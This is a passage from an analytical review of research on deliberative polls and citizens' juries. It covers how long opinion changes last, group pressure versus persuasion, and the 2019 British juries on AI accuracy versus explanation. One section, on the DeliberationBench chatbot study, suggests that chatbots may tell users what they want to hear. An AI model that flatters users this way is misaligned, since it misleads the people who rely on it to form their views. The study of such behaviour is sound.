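Goyal and colleagues also report standardised effect sizes of 1.64 and 1.83, which researchers would normally call very large. Each is the average difference in τ divided by how much that difference varies from question to question. Both are high because nearly every question showed a similar effect, which does not mean that anyone's opinion moved a long way.

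The effect of discussion on disagreement varied. In 2022, participants' answers moved further apart on 28 questions and closer together on 43, and on the typical question they converged less than the controls' answers did. In 2023, they converged more than the controls' answers, with variance falling by over 10% on 20 of the 44 questions. Members of a panel on fairness criteria could therefore end up further apart than they began.

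Participants who started with extreme opinions moderated only slightly more than controls did. The correlation between a person's starting opinion and how far they then moved in the opposite direction was 0.591 among participants and 0.582 among controls in 2022, and 0.564 and 0.526 in 2023. Random answers alone would produce a correlation of about 0.71.

Random assignment makes the Meta forums a stronger test than the Dallas event, but the analysis covers only people who completed both surveys. Joining up to four discussion sessions takes more commitment than answering questions, so the participants who finished may have been keener than the controls.

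### Follow-ups from three months to a year

In 2023 Stanford held another national poll, on electoral reform, with online discussion and automated moderation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's follow-up report, *America in One Room*, gives results for more than 500 participants about three months later, alongside those for a control group. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each position.

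| Position | Before | After | Three months later | Change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions when they leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 8 of 15 points |
| Do not let party representatives challenge voters at the polls and during the count | 49% | 72% | 59% | 10 of 23 points |
| Let voters rank the candidates in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 5 of 9 points |
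| Audit a random sample of ballots in every election | 57% | 64% | 64% | 7 of 7 points |
| Make each state's chief electoral officer non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | 5 of 5 points |

After three months, about half of each of the three larger shifts had disappeared, while the two smaller ones remained in full. The lab concludes that the changes had "significant staying power". This is fair for the proposals it lists, but it lists only those on which the change in participants' views still differed significantly from the change in the controls' views. A proposal whose support had returned to its original level would not appear, so the results cannot show what share of all the changes lasted.

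The organisers of a Hungarian poll gave a fuller account, reporting the changes that faded as well as those that lasted. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, describe a weekend in Kaposvár in June 2008 on unemployment and European integration. They interviewed 90 of the 108 participants again in August 2009, along with 96 people who had been interested in the event but did not attend.

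Opinions moved significantly on half of the 20 items by the end of the weekend, but most of those changes later disappeared. The share who thought benefits should go to everyone in need rose from 53% to 80%, then fell to 59%. The share who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for everyone fell from 38% to 17%, then rose to 43%.

Lengyel and colleagues attribute only two lasting differences to the event. Participants wanted a larger share of taxes to go to the European Union (10% before, 23% straight afterwards and 19% a year later), while the controls' answer hardly changed. On free markets, participants ended up about where they had started, but the controls had become more sceptical during the financial crisis. The event may have kept participants from becoming more sceptical too, an effect that would not have shown up in a before-and-after survey of participants alone.

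Participants' opinions moved no further over the whole period than the controls' did. Lengyel and colleagues call this their most important finding and conclude that deliberative polling does not change people's views permanently. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the study could have missed modest effects, but its result is consistent with the follow-up in Dallas.

Hall and colleagues followed up with participants in a one-day event on energy in Idaho. Average support for the five energy options hardly changed, except that nuclear power became less popular. But up to about 30% of individuals changed their preferences substantially, both during the event and in the following months. The later changes suggest that many opinions had not settled. The follow-up reached only 44 of the 61 participants, and the analysis left out the control groups, so some of these changes probably reflect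 the ordinary instability of survey answers.

A longer event may have more durable effects. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* reports that members of a six-day panel on energy and climate changed their opinions in two of the five policy areas, and that those changes had lasted when the members were surveyed again six months later. Siu, in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, found some persistent changes among more than 400 young Americans who met in July 2024 and answered further surveys before and after that year's election.

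The next table sets the follow-ups with comparable measures side by side.

| Event | Time to follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral reform, 2023 | 3 months | About half or more of the shift on most of the listed proposals |
| Six-day energy and climate panel | 6 months | Changes in 2 of 5 policy areas |
| Idaho energy poll, 2009 | 8 to 10 months | Few changes in averages at any point, and continuing individual movement |
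| America in One Room, 2019 | 10 months | No clear difference from controls in the overall policy score |
| Kaposvár, 2008 | 14 months | Lasting differences attributed to the event on 2 of 20 items |

The table is consistent with about half the change in opinion disappearing within a few months and most of the rest within a year. But the events differed in subject, length and format, and nobody surveyed the same participants on the same proposals at three, six and twelve months, so the rate of decay for any one kind of opinion is still a guess. For a poll on fairness criteria, a follow-up within a few months would probably overstate how much of the change lasts.

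### Beliefs about consequences and basic values

Correcting a mistaken belief about what a fairness criterion does seems easier than changing someone's values, and a poll on climate and energy offers some support for this. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a 2021 poll in which 962 Americans met online in 104 small groups with automated moderation, while 661 controls only answered surveys. Participants changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. Their change differed significantly from the control group's on 22 of the 27 questions that most divided the parties.

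Participants also became more likely to agree with four factual statements about climate change, and more worried about the environment. People whose agreement or worry rose most tended to move furthest towards supporting action, and this link was stronger among participants than among controls. We would expect this if learning about consequences changed their minds on policy. But the researchers measured agreement, worry and policy support in the same two surveys, so the change in policy support could also have influenced the other two. For example, people who come to support a policy may find it easier to accept facts that favour it.

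Voting intentions a year later show that deliberation can strengthen the link between priorities and choices. Among people who called climate the most important issue, participants were 10% more likely than controls to want a Democratic Congress. Among those who thought climate unimportant, participants were 23% less likely to want one. There was no such pattern for crime, which the groups had not discussed. Participants seem to have become clearer about what followed from their priorities, so those with different priorities moved in opposite directions.

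The poll on electoral reform fits less well with the idea that beliefs change and values don't. The share who believed that ranking candidates would better reflect the public's views rose from 43% to 56% and was 51% three months later. Support for making sure that everyone who wants to vote can do so, which the lab calls a "value-laden goal", rose from 75% to 92% and then fell to 85%. The goal gained more support than the belief and kept about the same share of the gain. But people could support this goal, which three-quarters already shared, without giving up much, while a jury that chooses between reliable flags and equal error rates has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

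In Kaposvár, how much people learned did not predict how far their opinions moved. The knowledge test had only nine questions, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a better-informed jury changed its mind because of the information. *How deliberation makes better citizens* (Hansen and Normann Andersen, 2007) reports considerable changes of opinion among 364 Danes who discussed whether to adopt the euro. According to Lengyel and colleagues, a follow-up found that participants had drifted part of the way back to their original positions but kept what they had learned.

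Hall and colleagues explain how new facts can change many people's opinions without changing the average opinion. After a briefing, someone worried about the climate may decide that nuclear power is the best option, while someone worried about cost draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Both have changed their view of the policy without changing their values. Members of a jury on fairness criteria could divide in the same way after learning how predictive parity affects false positive rates.

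Discussion may also make answers steadier without moving them in a particular direction. Jensen, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening*, surveyed Danish participants several times and found that answers agreed more closely between the later surveys than between the first two. This would be expected if people guessed at first and then formed an opinion, but they may also have grown used to the questions.

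### Who attends, who answers again and who evaluates

Most people organisers approach never take part. In Kaposvár, interviewers questioned 1,514 people, 435 said they were willing to come, and 108 came. In Idaho, researchers wrote to 2,000 people and 61 attended. People who give up a day or a weekend to attend may be more interested in the subject or more open to persuasion than those who don't. In Kaposvár they were also older. People under 45 made up 37% of the original sample but 26% of the participants in the follow-up.

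A well-chosen control group deals with part of this problem. The Kaposvár controls had also expressed interest, which makes them more comparable to the participants than a random sample would be, though the reasons they did not attend may still set them apart. In Dallas, participants and controls were equally inclined at the start to think their opponents had good reasons, and they did about equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions. These checks make it less likely that the groups were different kinds of people, but they cannot show that the rest of the public would have moved as far as the participants did.

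People who drop out before a follow-up can also distort the result. Fishkin and colleagues found that the differences in background between participants and controls stayed about the same from one survey to the next, so uneven dropout by age, education or party is less of a concern. But people who remember an event fondly may be more willing to answer questions about it a year later, and they may also be the ones it affected most. If so, the follow-ups overstate how much of the change lasts.

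The statistical tests may also overstate how certain the results are. Fishkin and colleagues tested changes in the average policy scores with a method that treats each person as an independent case, but the participants in Dallas made up roughly 40 groups, whose members influenced one another. Ignoring this grouping tends to make chance differences look like real ones.

The organisers of most of the large events also evaluated them. Fishkin co-wrote both papers on the Dallas event, and the Helena Group Foundation helped convene it and paid for the research on its lasting effects. Several of the researchers who analysed the Meta forums work at Stanford, which runs the platform. Organisers have still published unwelcome results, as Fishkin's own team did when it found that policy views largely reverted. The greater risk is that some results get more attention than others. The three-month report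 on electoral reform describes the changes that lasted, while the Hungarian team, which also ran its own event, counted those that did not and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion.

An outside team could reduce this risk in a poll on fairness criteria by announcing the questions and follow-up dates in advance. It would then have to publish the results for every criterion, including any that participants supported at the end of the weekend but later abandoned.

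## Transcripts and group records: reasons or group pressure

Surveys before and after an event show that opinions changed, but not why. To find out, researchers have studied transcripts and records of how opinions changed in each small group. Participants in these studies discussed subjects such as crime, voting rules, migration and government budgets, but not fairness criteria.

### What each explanation predicts

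Persuasion by argument and pressure from the group should leave different traces in the records.

| | If arguments persuade people | If people give in to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves | Anyone who hears a convincing argument, including people in the majority | Mainly people in the minority |
| Towards whom | Towards the better-argued position, whoever holds it | Towards the majority or members with higher status |
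| Members who say nothing | They move too, because they hear the same arguments | They move less, because nobody knows their view |
| Rooms with better arguments | They move further | They move no further than other rooms with the same balance of opinion |
| Private answers afterwards | They match what people said in the room | They stay closer to people's original views |

None of these tests is decisive. Some people stay silent because they feel pressure. A juror who learns that eight of ten colleagues prefer equalized odds might also treat this as evidence in its favour, without hearing any argument, and then sincerely report the new view in private. In the Colorado experiment with like-minded groups, people's anonymous answers became more extreme, so a private change of view can follow a one-sided discussion.

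### Group records from 21 deliberative polls

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, tested whether groups move in the directions that pressure would predict. They combined records from 21 deliberative polls, with 372 small groups and 5,736 participants. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs, such as one group's opinions on the punishment of criminals. The researchers put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated three measures for each pair:

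- Homogenization is the standard deviation of the group's answers before discussion minus the standard deviation afterwards. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) A positive number means that members' answers became more alike.
- Polarization is how far the group's average moved towards the end of the scale it was already nearer to. A negative number means that the group moderated.
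- Domination is how far the group's average moved in the direction of its socially advantaged members' initial average. A negative number means that the group moved the other way.

Suppose a group's average on a proposal starts at 0.60, and the average among its men starts at 0.70. If the group's average rises to 0.65, polarization and domination by men are both 0.05. If it falls to 0.55, both are −0.05. "Domination" here refers only to the direction of the change in opinion, so a group can show it even if the men hardly spoke.

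| Measure | Average size | Share of pairs in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by better-educated men with higher incomes | −0.015 | 46.6% |

If group pressure were the main influence, the averages should be well above zero and the shares well above half. Only homogenization was clearly more common than its opposite, and it was slight. In a group of 20 whose answers are spread across most of the scale, two people each moving 0.1 towards the middle would produce about as much homogenization. The average movement away from the extremes was about a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

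People did change their views, so stubbornness does not explain the small averages. Individuals' answers moved by 0.20 on average, or two points out of ten, and groups' averages moved by 0.09. Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits. They suggest that the slight moderation may be a correction, because like-minded friends and one-sided media had made people's opinions more extreme before they arrived.

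Careless or made-up answers in the first survey could also explain these numbers. If there were many, some groups would appear to start further from neutral than their members' real views and then drift back in the second survey, which would count as moderation. Answers can also become more alike without any discussion, as they did among the controls in the Meta forums. The analysis of the 21 polls does not compare participants with control groups, so it cannot separate these effects from those of deliberation. Its results are good evidence against strong, regular pressure towards the extremes or towards the views of advantaged members, but much weaker evidence that reasons changed people's views.

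### How small averages can hide pressure in a single room

Groups' averages shifted by a mean of 0.092 regardless of direction, but the net shift was only 0.022, away from the nearer extreme. The groups that polarized must therefore have moved towards the extreme by roughly 0.08, and the groups that moderated must have moved away from it by roughly 0.10. A shift of 0.08 is about 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of the polarizing groups may have heard better arguments for the side they moved towards, while others may have given in to an overbearing member.

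Some kinds of pressure would not affect the averages. If every group followed its most talkative member, some groups would move up and others down, so polarization and domination could both average zero. Homogenization should capture some of this pressure, and it occurred in about six out of ten pairs. It tended to occur with polarization, though the correlation was modest (0.36), so in some groups members' views both converged and moved towards the extreme.

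An average over hundreds of groups is more reassuring to someone choosing a method than to someone relying on one jury's verdict, because a few speakers can dominate a single group. This happened in one of the teams that discussed fairness criteria in *EARN Fairness*.

Besides the lack of a joint verdict, Luskin and colleagues, who include Fishkin, give two reasons why deliberative polls may produce less conformity than other formats. Moderators discourage participants from announcing which policy they favour and do not allow votes or shows of hands during discussion. Random sampling and random assignment make each group more likely to hear a range of views. A citizens' jury can use random selection and perhaps ban early votes, but it still has to reach a verdict. The results therefore apply more directly to a deliberative poll on fairness criteria than to a jury.

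### Who talks most and who gets their way

Critics of deliberation expect well-educated white men to do most of the talking and to persuade others. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, checked both expectations with transcripts from Shaping Our Future. In this 2021 online deliberative poll, young Americans, mostly students, discussed voting rules, a climate jobs programme and economic inequality.

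Advantaged participants talked more. Being male was associated with 34% more speaking time on the first day and 54% more on the second, and being white with 22% and 27% more. But groups moved towards the initial opinions of their advantaged members in only 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how Kim defined advantage. The figure for men was 55% of 448 cases, which may reflect a slight pull towards men's opinions but could also be chance, because each group supplied several cases and they were not independent.

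Kim also identified the most expressive quarter of each group, based on how long and how often people spoke, how many arguments they gave and how formal their language was. Disagreeing with these members at the start predicted a person's final opinion on only two of the eight proposals. People moved towards the expressive members on ranked-choice voting. Those who initially disagreed with the expressive members became less supportive of letting vulnerable communities set the priorities of the climate jobs programme. This suggests that fluent speakers did not regularly get their way.

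Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, studied 99 groups from five American deliberative polls. Men and women spoke about equally, and people who talked more had no more influence on others' opinions. On average, about half the groups moved towards the initial opinions of their more privileged members (52% for men, 54% for people with a degree, 53% for people with higher incomes and 48% for white participants). But the figure for people with a degree ranged from 45% to 71% across the polls. These five polls also appear to be among the 21 that Luskin and colleagues analysed, so the two results are not independent.

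Jurors can move towards educated members' views without being pressured. They have good reason to follow a better-informed colleague on the arithmetic of error rates, but much less reason to do so on which error matters more. None of these measures separates the two kinds of deference.

### What speakers said and how their rooms moved

Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from the same event to test whether the content of a discussion predicts how views change afterward. Their data cover 617 participants in 116 groups. Each group discussed three or five of the eight proposals, which gave 460 group-proposal pairs.

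A language model rated 6,232 statements for expressed support (0 for against the proposal, 1 for neutral, 2 for in favour) and scored, from 1 to 5, how well the speaker justified the point and how novel it was. The researchers averaged each room's scores and compared them with the change in the room's average opinion, allowing for its initial opinion, the number of statements and the proposal under discussion.

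Four graduate students labelled 40 of the statements to check the model's ratings of support. All four agreed on only 15, so the task is hard for people too. The researchers compared the model with each student to see which came closer to the average of the other three students. Of the 160 comparisons, the model was closer in 36, the student was closer in 10, and 114 were ties. The model was therefore about as reliable as a person, and averaging over a discussion should cancel out some of the errors.

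Each additional point of expressed support was associated with a 1.60-point shift in the room's average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10. If statements were neutral on average in one room and halfway between neutral and supportive in another, the second room's average opinion would shift by 0.8 points more. On average, 28% of the people in a room said nothing about a given proposal. Their opinions also followed the discussion, moving 1.19 points for each point of support.

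The link was stronger where speakers justified their points better. The table gives the shift that went with one more point of support.

| | Room with average justification | Room scoring one point higher on justification |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the room | 1.60 | 2.07 |
| People who said nothing on the proposal | 1.19 | 2.10 |

The novelty of the statements made no clear difference. Goyal and colleagues suggest that facilitators should emphasize giving reasons more than introducing new information. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the effect of novelty is estimated so imprecisely that its true size could be nearly as large as the estimated effect of justification.

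The main result is consistent with both persuasion and group pressure. When most statements in a discussion favour a proposal, people hear more arguments for it and also learn that most of the speakers support it. They could then move towards it because the arguments persuaded them or because they wanted to fit in.

The discussion may also have caused little of the change, because participants answered the first survey before they received the briefing. Someone who came to support a wealth tax while reading the briefing at home would speak in favour of it and then report a change of opinion, even if nobody in the room had influenced them. The result for silent members is less open to this objection, because their own statements cannot have contributed to the measured support. But they may have been reacting to something else, such as how friendly or confident the speakers were. The event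 had no control group, and the researchers say that their results do not establish cause and effect.

The result for justification is the best evidence of persuasion, since people who were only following the majority would have no reason to respond to how well a statement was justified. However, the model scored a statement as well justified if it included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". In a discussion of risk tools, a moving story about one harmless person in jail could score higher than a sound explanation of why predictive parity leads to unequal false positive rates. Anecdotes can be good reasons, because they show how an error harms the person it affects, but a high score does not mean that the argument was sound.

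### Reasons and repetition in EuroPolis

EuroPolis was a deliberative poll with participants from across the European Union. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2014), in *Deliberative and non-deliberative persuasion*, used its discussions of migration to compare deliberative persuasion, in which people respond to statements backed by reasons, with non-deliberative persuasion, in which they move towards whichever position they hear most often. According to Goyal and colleagues, the study covered 13 small groups and found that statements backed by reasons led to more opinion change.

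The comparison with repetition is useful because repeating a claim a fourth time adds no new argument. But people can still learn from it how widely others share the view, so following a repeated position is not always giving in to pressure. With only 13 groups, one or two unusual discussions could greatly affect the result.

Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, asked whether some people are better placed than others to deliberate. They scored speeches on an index of discourse quality, which covers reason-giving, respect and concern for the common good. Kim reports that working-class participants scored lower mainly because the index treated mentioning the global economy as a sign of concern for the common good, and they did not mention it. They did not give fewer reasons. Researchers scoring a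 discussion of fairness criteria would also have to choose what to count. An index that rewarded only talk of error rates would give a lower score to a juror who described what it is like to be wrongly flagged.

Smets and Isernia compared EuroPolis participants with a control group and found that people's existing leanings influenced how their attitudes changed more than a purely deliberative model would predict. This influence differed between participants and controls, and from issue to issue. Two people can therefore hear the same arguments and respond differently without either giving in to the group.

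### Random seating at 339 tables

Random seating, unlike transcripts, can show what would have happened if the same person had sat in a different group. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied town hall meetings on the American budget deficit held on the same day in 19 cities. The organisers recruited nearly 3,000 people through local groups and seated them at random, typically ten to a table, with a trained moderator. The analysis covers 2,793 people at 339 tables. On arrival and again at the end of the day, they gave their views on six ways to reduce the deficit.

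Random seating left some tables with more conservatives and others with more liberals. People at the more conservative tables became more conservative, and people at the more liberal tables became more liberal. Because the seating was random, the mix of people at each table must have caused this difference.

Esterling and colleagues found no sign that liberals moved especially far when they sat with other liberals, or conservatives when they sat with other conservatives, as group polarization would also require. They did find that people at the same table moved together on particular policies, such as a federal sales tax, in ways that left–right ideology did not explain. This was about equally true of liberals, moderates and conservatives. All these results held when they repeated the analysis with data from a 2007 event on health care in California.

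People who found the discussion informative tended to move towards policies that their own side usually dislikes. Liberals became more favourable to spending cuts, and conservatives to taxing the rich. We would expect this if participants had learned something about the deficit. But people may also call a discussion informative because it changed their minds.

Esterling and colleagues argue that conformity cannot explain the effect of who sat at each table, because people completed the final survey privately and had no reason to show it to anyone. Privacy makes it less likely that people reported views they didn't hold, but as in Colorado, they may have adopted the group's view out of loyalty or because agreement made them more confident. The random seating also cannot separate the effect of hearing conservative arguments from the effect of sitting with conservatives, since a table with more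 conservatives has more of both.

The findings also depend on a fairly elaborate statistical model, which the researchers designed to separate real changes of opinion from noise in the survey answers. With a simpler method from earlier research, the mix of people at a table had a significant effect on only two of the six policies, and neither effect remained significant after a correction for testing all six. The researchers have a good argument for removing the noise, but the result would be more convincing if it appeared under both methods.

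### Whether preferences fit people's own reasons

The political scientist Simon Niemeyer and colleagues take a different approach with the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after deliberation, participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, the researchers compare how much the two agree on the considerations with how much they agree on the options. The index is high when these two levels of agreement are similar across pairs.

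An index that compares people's agreement on concerns with their agreement on policy can separate changes that look identical in a survey asking only which criterion people prefer. Suppose Ana and Ben both care most about not flagging harmless people, while Carla cares most that a flag means the same thing in every group. Ana prefers equalized odds, and Ben and Carla prefer predictive parity. If Ben learns what predictive parity does to false positive rates and switches to equalized odds, his preference now matches his concern, and the index should rise. If Carla also switches because the other two want to finish, she agrees with them on the policy but still not on what matters, and the index should fall.

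The index cannot distinguish rationalization from a change of mind for good reasons. Carla might justify her switch to herself by deciding that false positives were her main concern all along, and her answers would then be consistent. The index also cannot detect a shared mistake. If everyone wrongly believes that predictive parity equalizes false positive rates, people who worry about false positives will consistently support the wrong criterion.

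### Information with and without other people

Another way to look for group pressure is to give people information and arguments without a group. The New Haven poll suggested that a briefing alone does little. But people in a discussion also hear arguments the briefing may not contain, and they have to respond to them.

Maier and Bächtiger (2024), in *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, tested a minimal form of deliberation with almost 300 German citizens on whether foreigners living in Germany should have political rights. Some participants only received information, others also responded to a set of arguments, and a control group did neither. People who responded to the arguments could give more arguments and had more complex views of the issue. Those who already had negative views became more sceptical.

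Maier and Bächtiger call this a clarification effect, in which people work out more fully what they already thought. The richer arguments support that reading, although people can also become better at defending a view without examining it. A survey that measured only opinions would record the same change as a move towards an extreme, which a reader might attribute to group pressure. Jurors who lean towards predictive parity could also come to favour it more strongly after studying both criteria, without pressure from anyone.

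AI chatbots let researchers run larger studies of conversation without a group. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and asked 4,088 people for their views before and after a conversation with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About half of the topics were political, such as taxes and voting, and the others concerned how chatbots should behave. The researchers randomly assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss one of the topics and the rest to chat about travel.

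The chatbot conversations lasted ten minutes on average. About 44% of the people who discussed a policy topic said that the chatbot had changed their views. Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction after these conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so answering the questions twice or using a chatbot does not by itself explain it.

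Nobody in these conversations faced a majority or worried about annoying the rest of a group. The similarity therefore suggests that information and arguments could account for part of the average change in a deliberative poll. It does not prove that they did, because another process, such as group pressure, could move opinion in the same direction. The chatbots may also have learned from published briefings and results of the same polls.

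In the deliberative polls, participants' answers became more alike, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbot conversations did not reproduce these two effects. Answers became slightly more spread out, and the gap between the parties hardly changed. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group, so the safer conclusion is only that the chatbots did not bring people's views closer together.

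Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a political opponent would. If so, part of what a group adds is sincere disagreement. Pressure to conform would also bring people's answers closer together, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of sincere disagreement. The polls also lasted much longer than ten minutes and used different samples in different years, so the presence of other people was not the only difference.

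## Citizens' juries and deliberative polls on AI systems

Several citizens' juries and deliberative polls have dealt with AI, on subjects ranging from kidney transplants to a state law on discrimination. None of those discussed in this section is known to have asked people to choose between fairness criteria such as predictive parity and equalized odds. The closest parallel is a pair of British juries in 2019, whose members had to give up some accuracy if they wanted an AI system to explain its decisions.

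### Accuracy against explanations

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was preparing guidance on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. Together with a patient-safety research centre in Manchester, it commissioned two juries of 18 people each, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) describes the five-day programme. On the first two days, one witness described the trade-off between accuracy and explanations, another covered the law, Andre Freitas argued for accuracy and Alan Winfield argued for explanations. On the next two days, jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders the police should send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting.

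For each use, jurors chose among the same three hypothetical systems. System A was right 75% of the time, less often than a human expert, and could explain its decisions fully. System B was right 85% of the time, about as often as an expert, and could show which facts mattered but not how. System C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation for its decisions. The table gives all 36 jurors' votes, as van der Veer and colleagues report them, and the number who said it was very or fairly important for the person affected to receive an explanation.

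| | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (75% accurate, full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B (85% accurate, partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C (95% accurate, no explanation) | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |
| Said an explanation was important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

In the kidney case, 13 jurors said an explanation was important, but only three voted for a system that would give one. So at least ten jurors valued explanations but gave them up when they had to weigh them against accuracy. A survey limited to whether explanations matter would have missed this. Van der Veer and colleagues cite one such survey, in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred AI that could explain itself, and point out that nobody asked the physicians how much accuracy they would give up for it.

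In the criminal justice vote, 15 jurors preferred system A for offenders, even though it makes 25 mistakes in every 100 decisions and system C makes five. No system won a majority. On the last day, jurors also answered general questions about AI decisions. None concluded that organisations should explain these decisions in every context, and only one thought they should explain an AI decision where a human would not normally explain the same decision.

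### Why jurors chose differently in different cases

How much jurors valued an explanation depended largely on what a person could do with it. A rejected job applicant could use it to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on in rehabilitation. A patient who has been matched with a kidney has less use for an explanation. As a group in Coventry put it, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Accuracy also meant less to jurors in recruitment, because they doubted that there was always one best person for a job. In criminal justice, some doubted that any system could predict who would reoffend.

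Jurors appealed to fairness in arguing both for accuracy and for explanations, so an organiser would have learned very little by asking only whether they wanted the "fair" system. In the health and recruitment cases, they tended to see the more accurate systems as fairer. One reason was that specialist doctors are not available around the clock, whereas a good system would give every stroke patient the same chance of a correct diagnosis. In criminal justice, they thought fairness required an explanation. Some wanted explanations so that people could find and correct bias in the data, while others hoped AI would correct the bias of human decision-makers.

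One juror pointed out that patients have to be fairly well to receive a kidney, so the data would contain few results for sicker people who might still benefit from one. Similar gaps affect fairness criteria, and a panel on a court's risk tool would need to notice that crime records are incomplete too. It is encouraging that a member of the public saw this problem after a few days, but one juror's comment does not show that the others understood or accepted it.

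Jurors wrote many of these reasons beside their votes, so some may be justifications they thought of after choosing. But the reasons differ between cases in ways that make sense, which would be less likely if jurors were just repeating a general attitude to AI.

### The same jury in two cities

The Manchester and Coventry juries had the same witnesses, materials and facilitators, and they voted similarly in three of the four cases. The exception was recruitment, where Manchester's jurors cast six votes each for systems A, B and C, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors voted for B. Subtracting Manchester's votes from the total leaves one Coventry vote for A and three for C.

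If jurors voted independently and the two cities did not really differ, a contrast at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 50. With four cases to compare, the chance of at least one such contrast rises to up to about one in 12, so luck is a possible explanation. Influence within the groups is another, since jurors who have spent four days together do not vote independently. One person in Coventry could have persuaded several others to choose the middle option. Without a vote at the start, nobody can tell whether Coventry's jurors converged on system B or already leaned towards it when they arrived.

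Whatever caused the difference between the juries, it matters to the organisation that has to act on the result. If the ICO had held only the Coventry jury, it would have heard a clear verdict in favour of a partly explainable recruitment system, whereas the Manchester jury alone would have suggested that the public was evenly split. In the health cases, where about nine in ten jurors agreed, either jury would have given the same answer. The most popular fairness criterion has varied from one survey to the next, so a jury choosing between predictive parity and equalized odds would probably be divided more as the juries were over recruitment. One jury would be a weak basis for that choice, and two might disagree.

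Agreement between the juries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a misleading talk or an unbalanced question would have swayed both in the same direction. To test for that, organisers would need to vary the witnesses or the wording between juries and check whether the verdict changed.

Juries run by the RSA, a British charity, come closer to such a test, because a different organiser asked about the same three fields. According to the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, participants who discussed criminal justice wanted humans to oversee AI decisions, and those who discussed recruitment worried about a lack of explanations and wanted an outside body to audit employers. Both results fit the 2019 votes. Participants who discussed healthcare were concerned mainly about empathy, which was not among the properties that distinguished systems A, B and C. The 2019 jurors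 also raised empathy in discussion, and regarded telling patients about a decision as part of a doctor's job. They could not vote for it, so it does not appear in the vote counts.

### No vote before the discussion

The two juries cannot show whether discussion changed anyone's view of the trade-off. Before choosing jurors, the organisers asked applicants how comfortable they were with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. Of the 36 people they selected, 23 were not very or not at all comfortable. The jurors voted on each case only after hearing the witnesses and discussing it. Neither the ICO nor van der Veer and colleagues report asking the question about automation again.

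Since 33 jurors chose system C for kidney matching, at least 20 of the 23 who had been uncomfortable with automation must have voted for a system that could not provide explanations. This doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds, because the two questions were different. Someone can dislike removing people from decisions in general and still want the most accurate kidney match, especially if a doctor delivers the news.

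The organisers' accounts suggest that jurors learned a good deal. The Health eResearch Centre's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI* says jurors first worried about lost jobs, hacking and robots taking over, then realised that companies already used AI for loans and dating apps, and came to see benefits such as fewer human errors. One Coventry juror told the Jefferson Center, which helped run the juries, that AI had been "absolutely unfamiliar and daunting" and that "now I feel like quite an expert". Such comments are weak evidence of a change of view, because the organisers chose which ones to publish. Saha and colleagues' tests also showed that feeling like an expert does not guarantee understanding.

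It would have been practical to measure the 2019 jurors' views before and after discussion. In January 2016, University of Manchester researchers ran two juries on the use of health records rather than AI, and according to the Health eResearch Centre, each juror completed a questionnaire at the start and again at the end. A private vote on the four cases on the first morning would have shown which of the 2019 jurors changed their views and in which direction. Voting early might make some people reluctant to change their minds later, but a private vote carries less of that risk than a show of hands.

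### Who the witnesses were and how the question was put

The gap between the health and non-health votes is the juries' main finding, and van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses may have contributed to it. In the health cases, jurors heard from people close to those affected by the decision: a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, but not from any rejected applicants or prosecuted offenders.

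It is hard to tell which way this moved the votes. Hearing from a patient who fears losing a kidney would draw jurors' attention to accuracy, which would help system C in the health cases. A rejected applicant would probably have asked for a reason, so including such a witness might have widened the difference between the fields further. Organisers could separate the effect of the field from the effect of the witness by having one jury hear from a patient and another from a hospital manager, with everything else the same.

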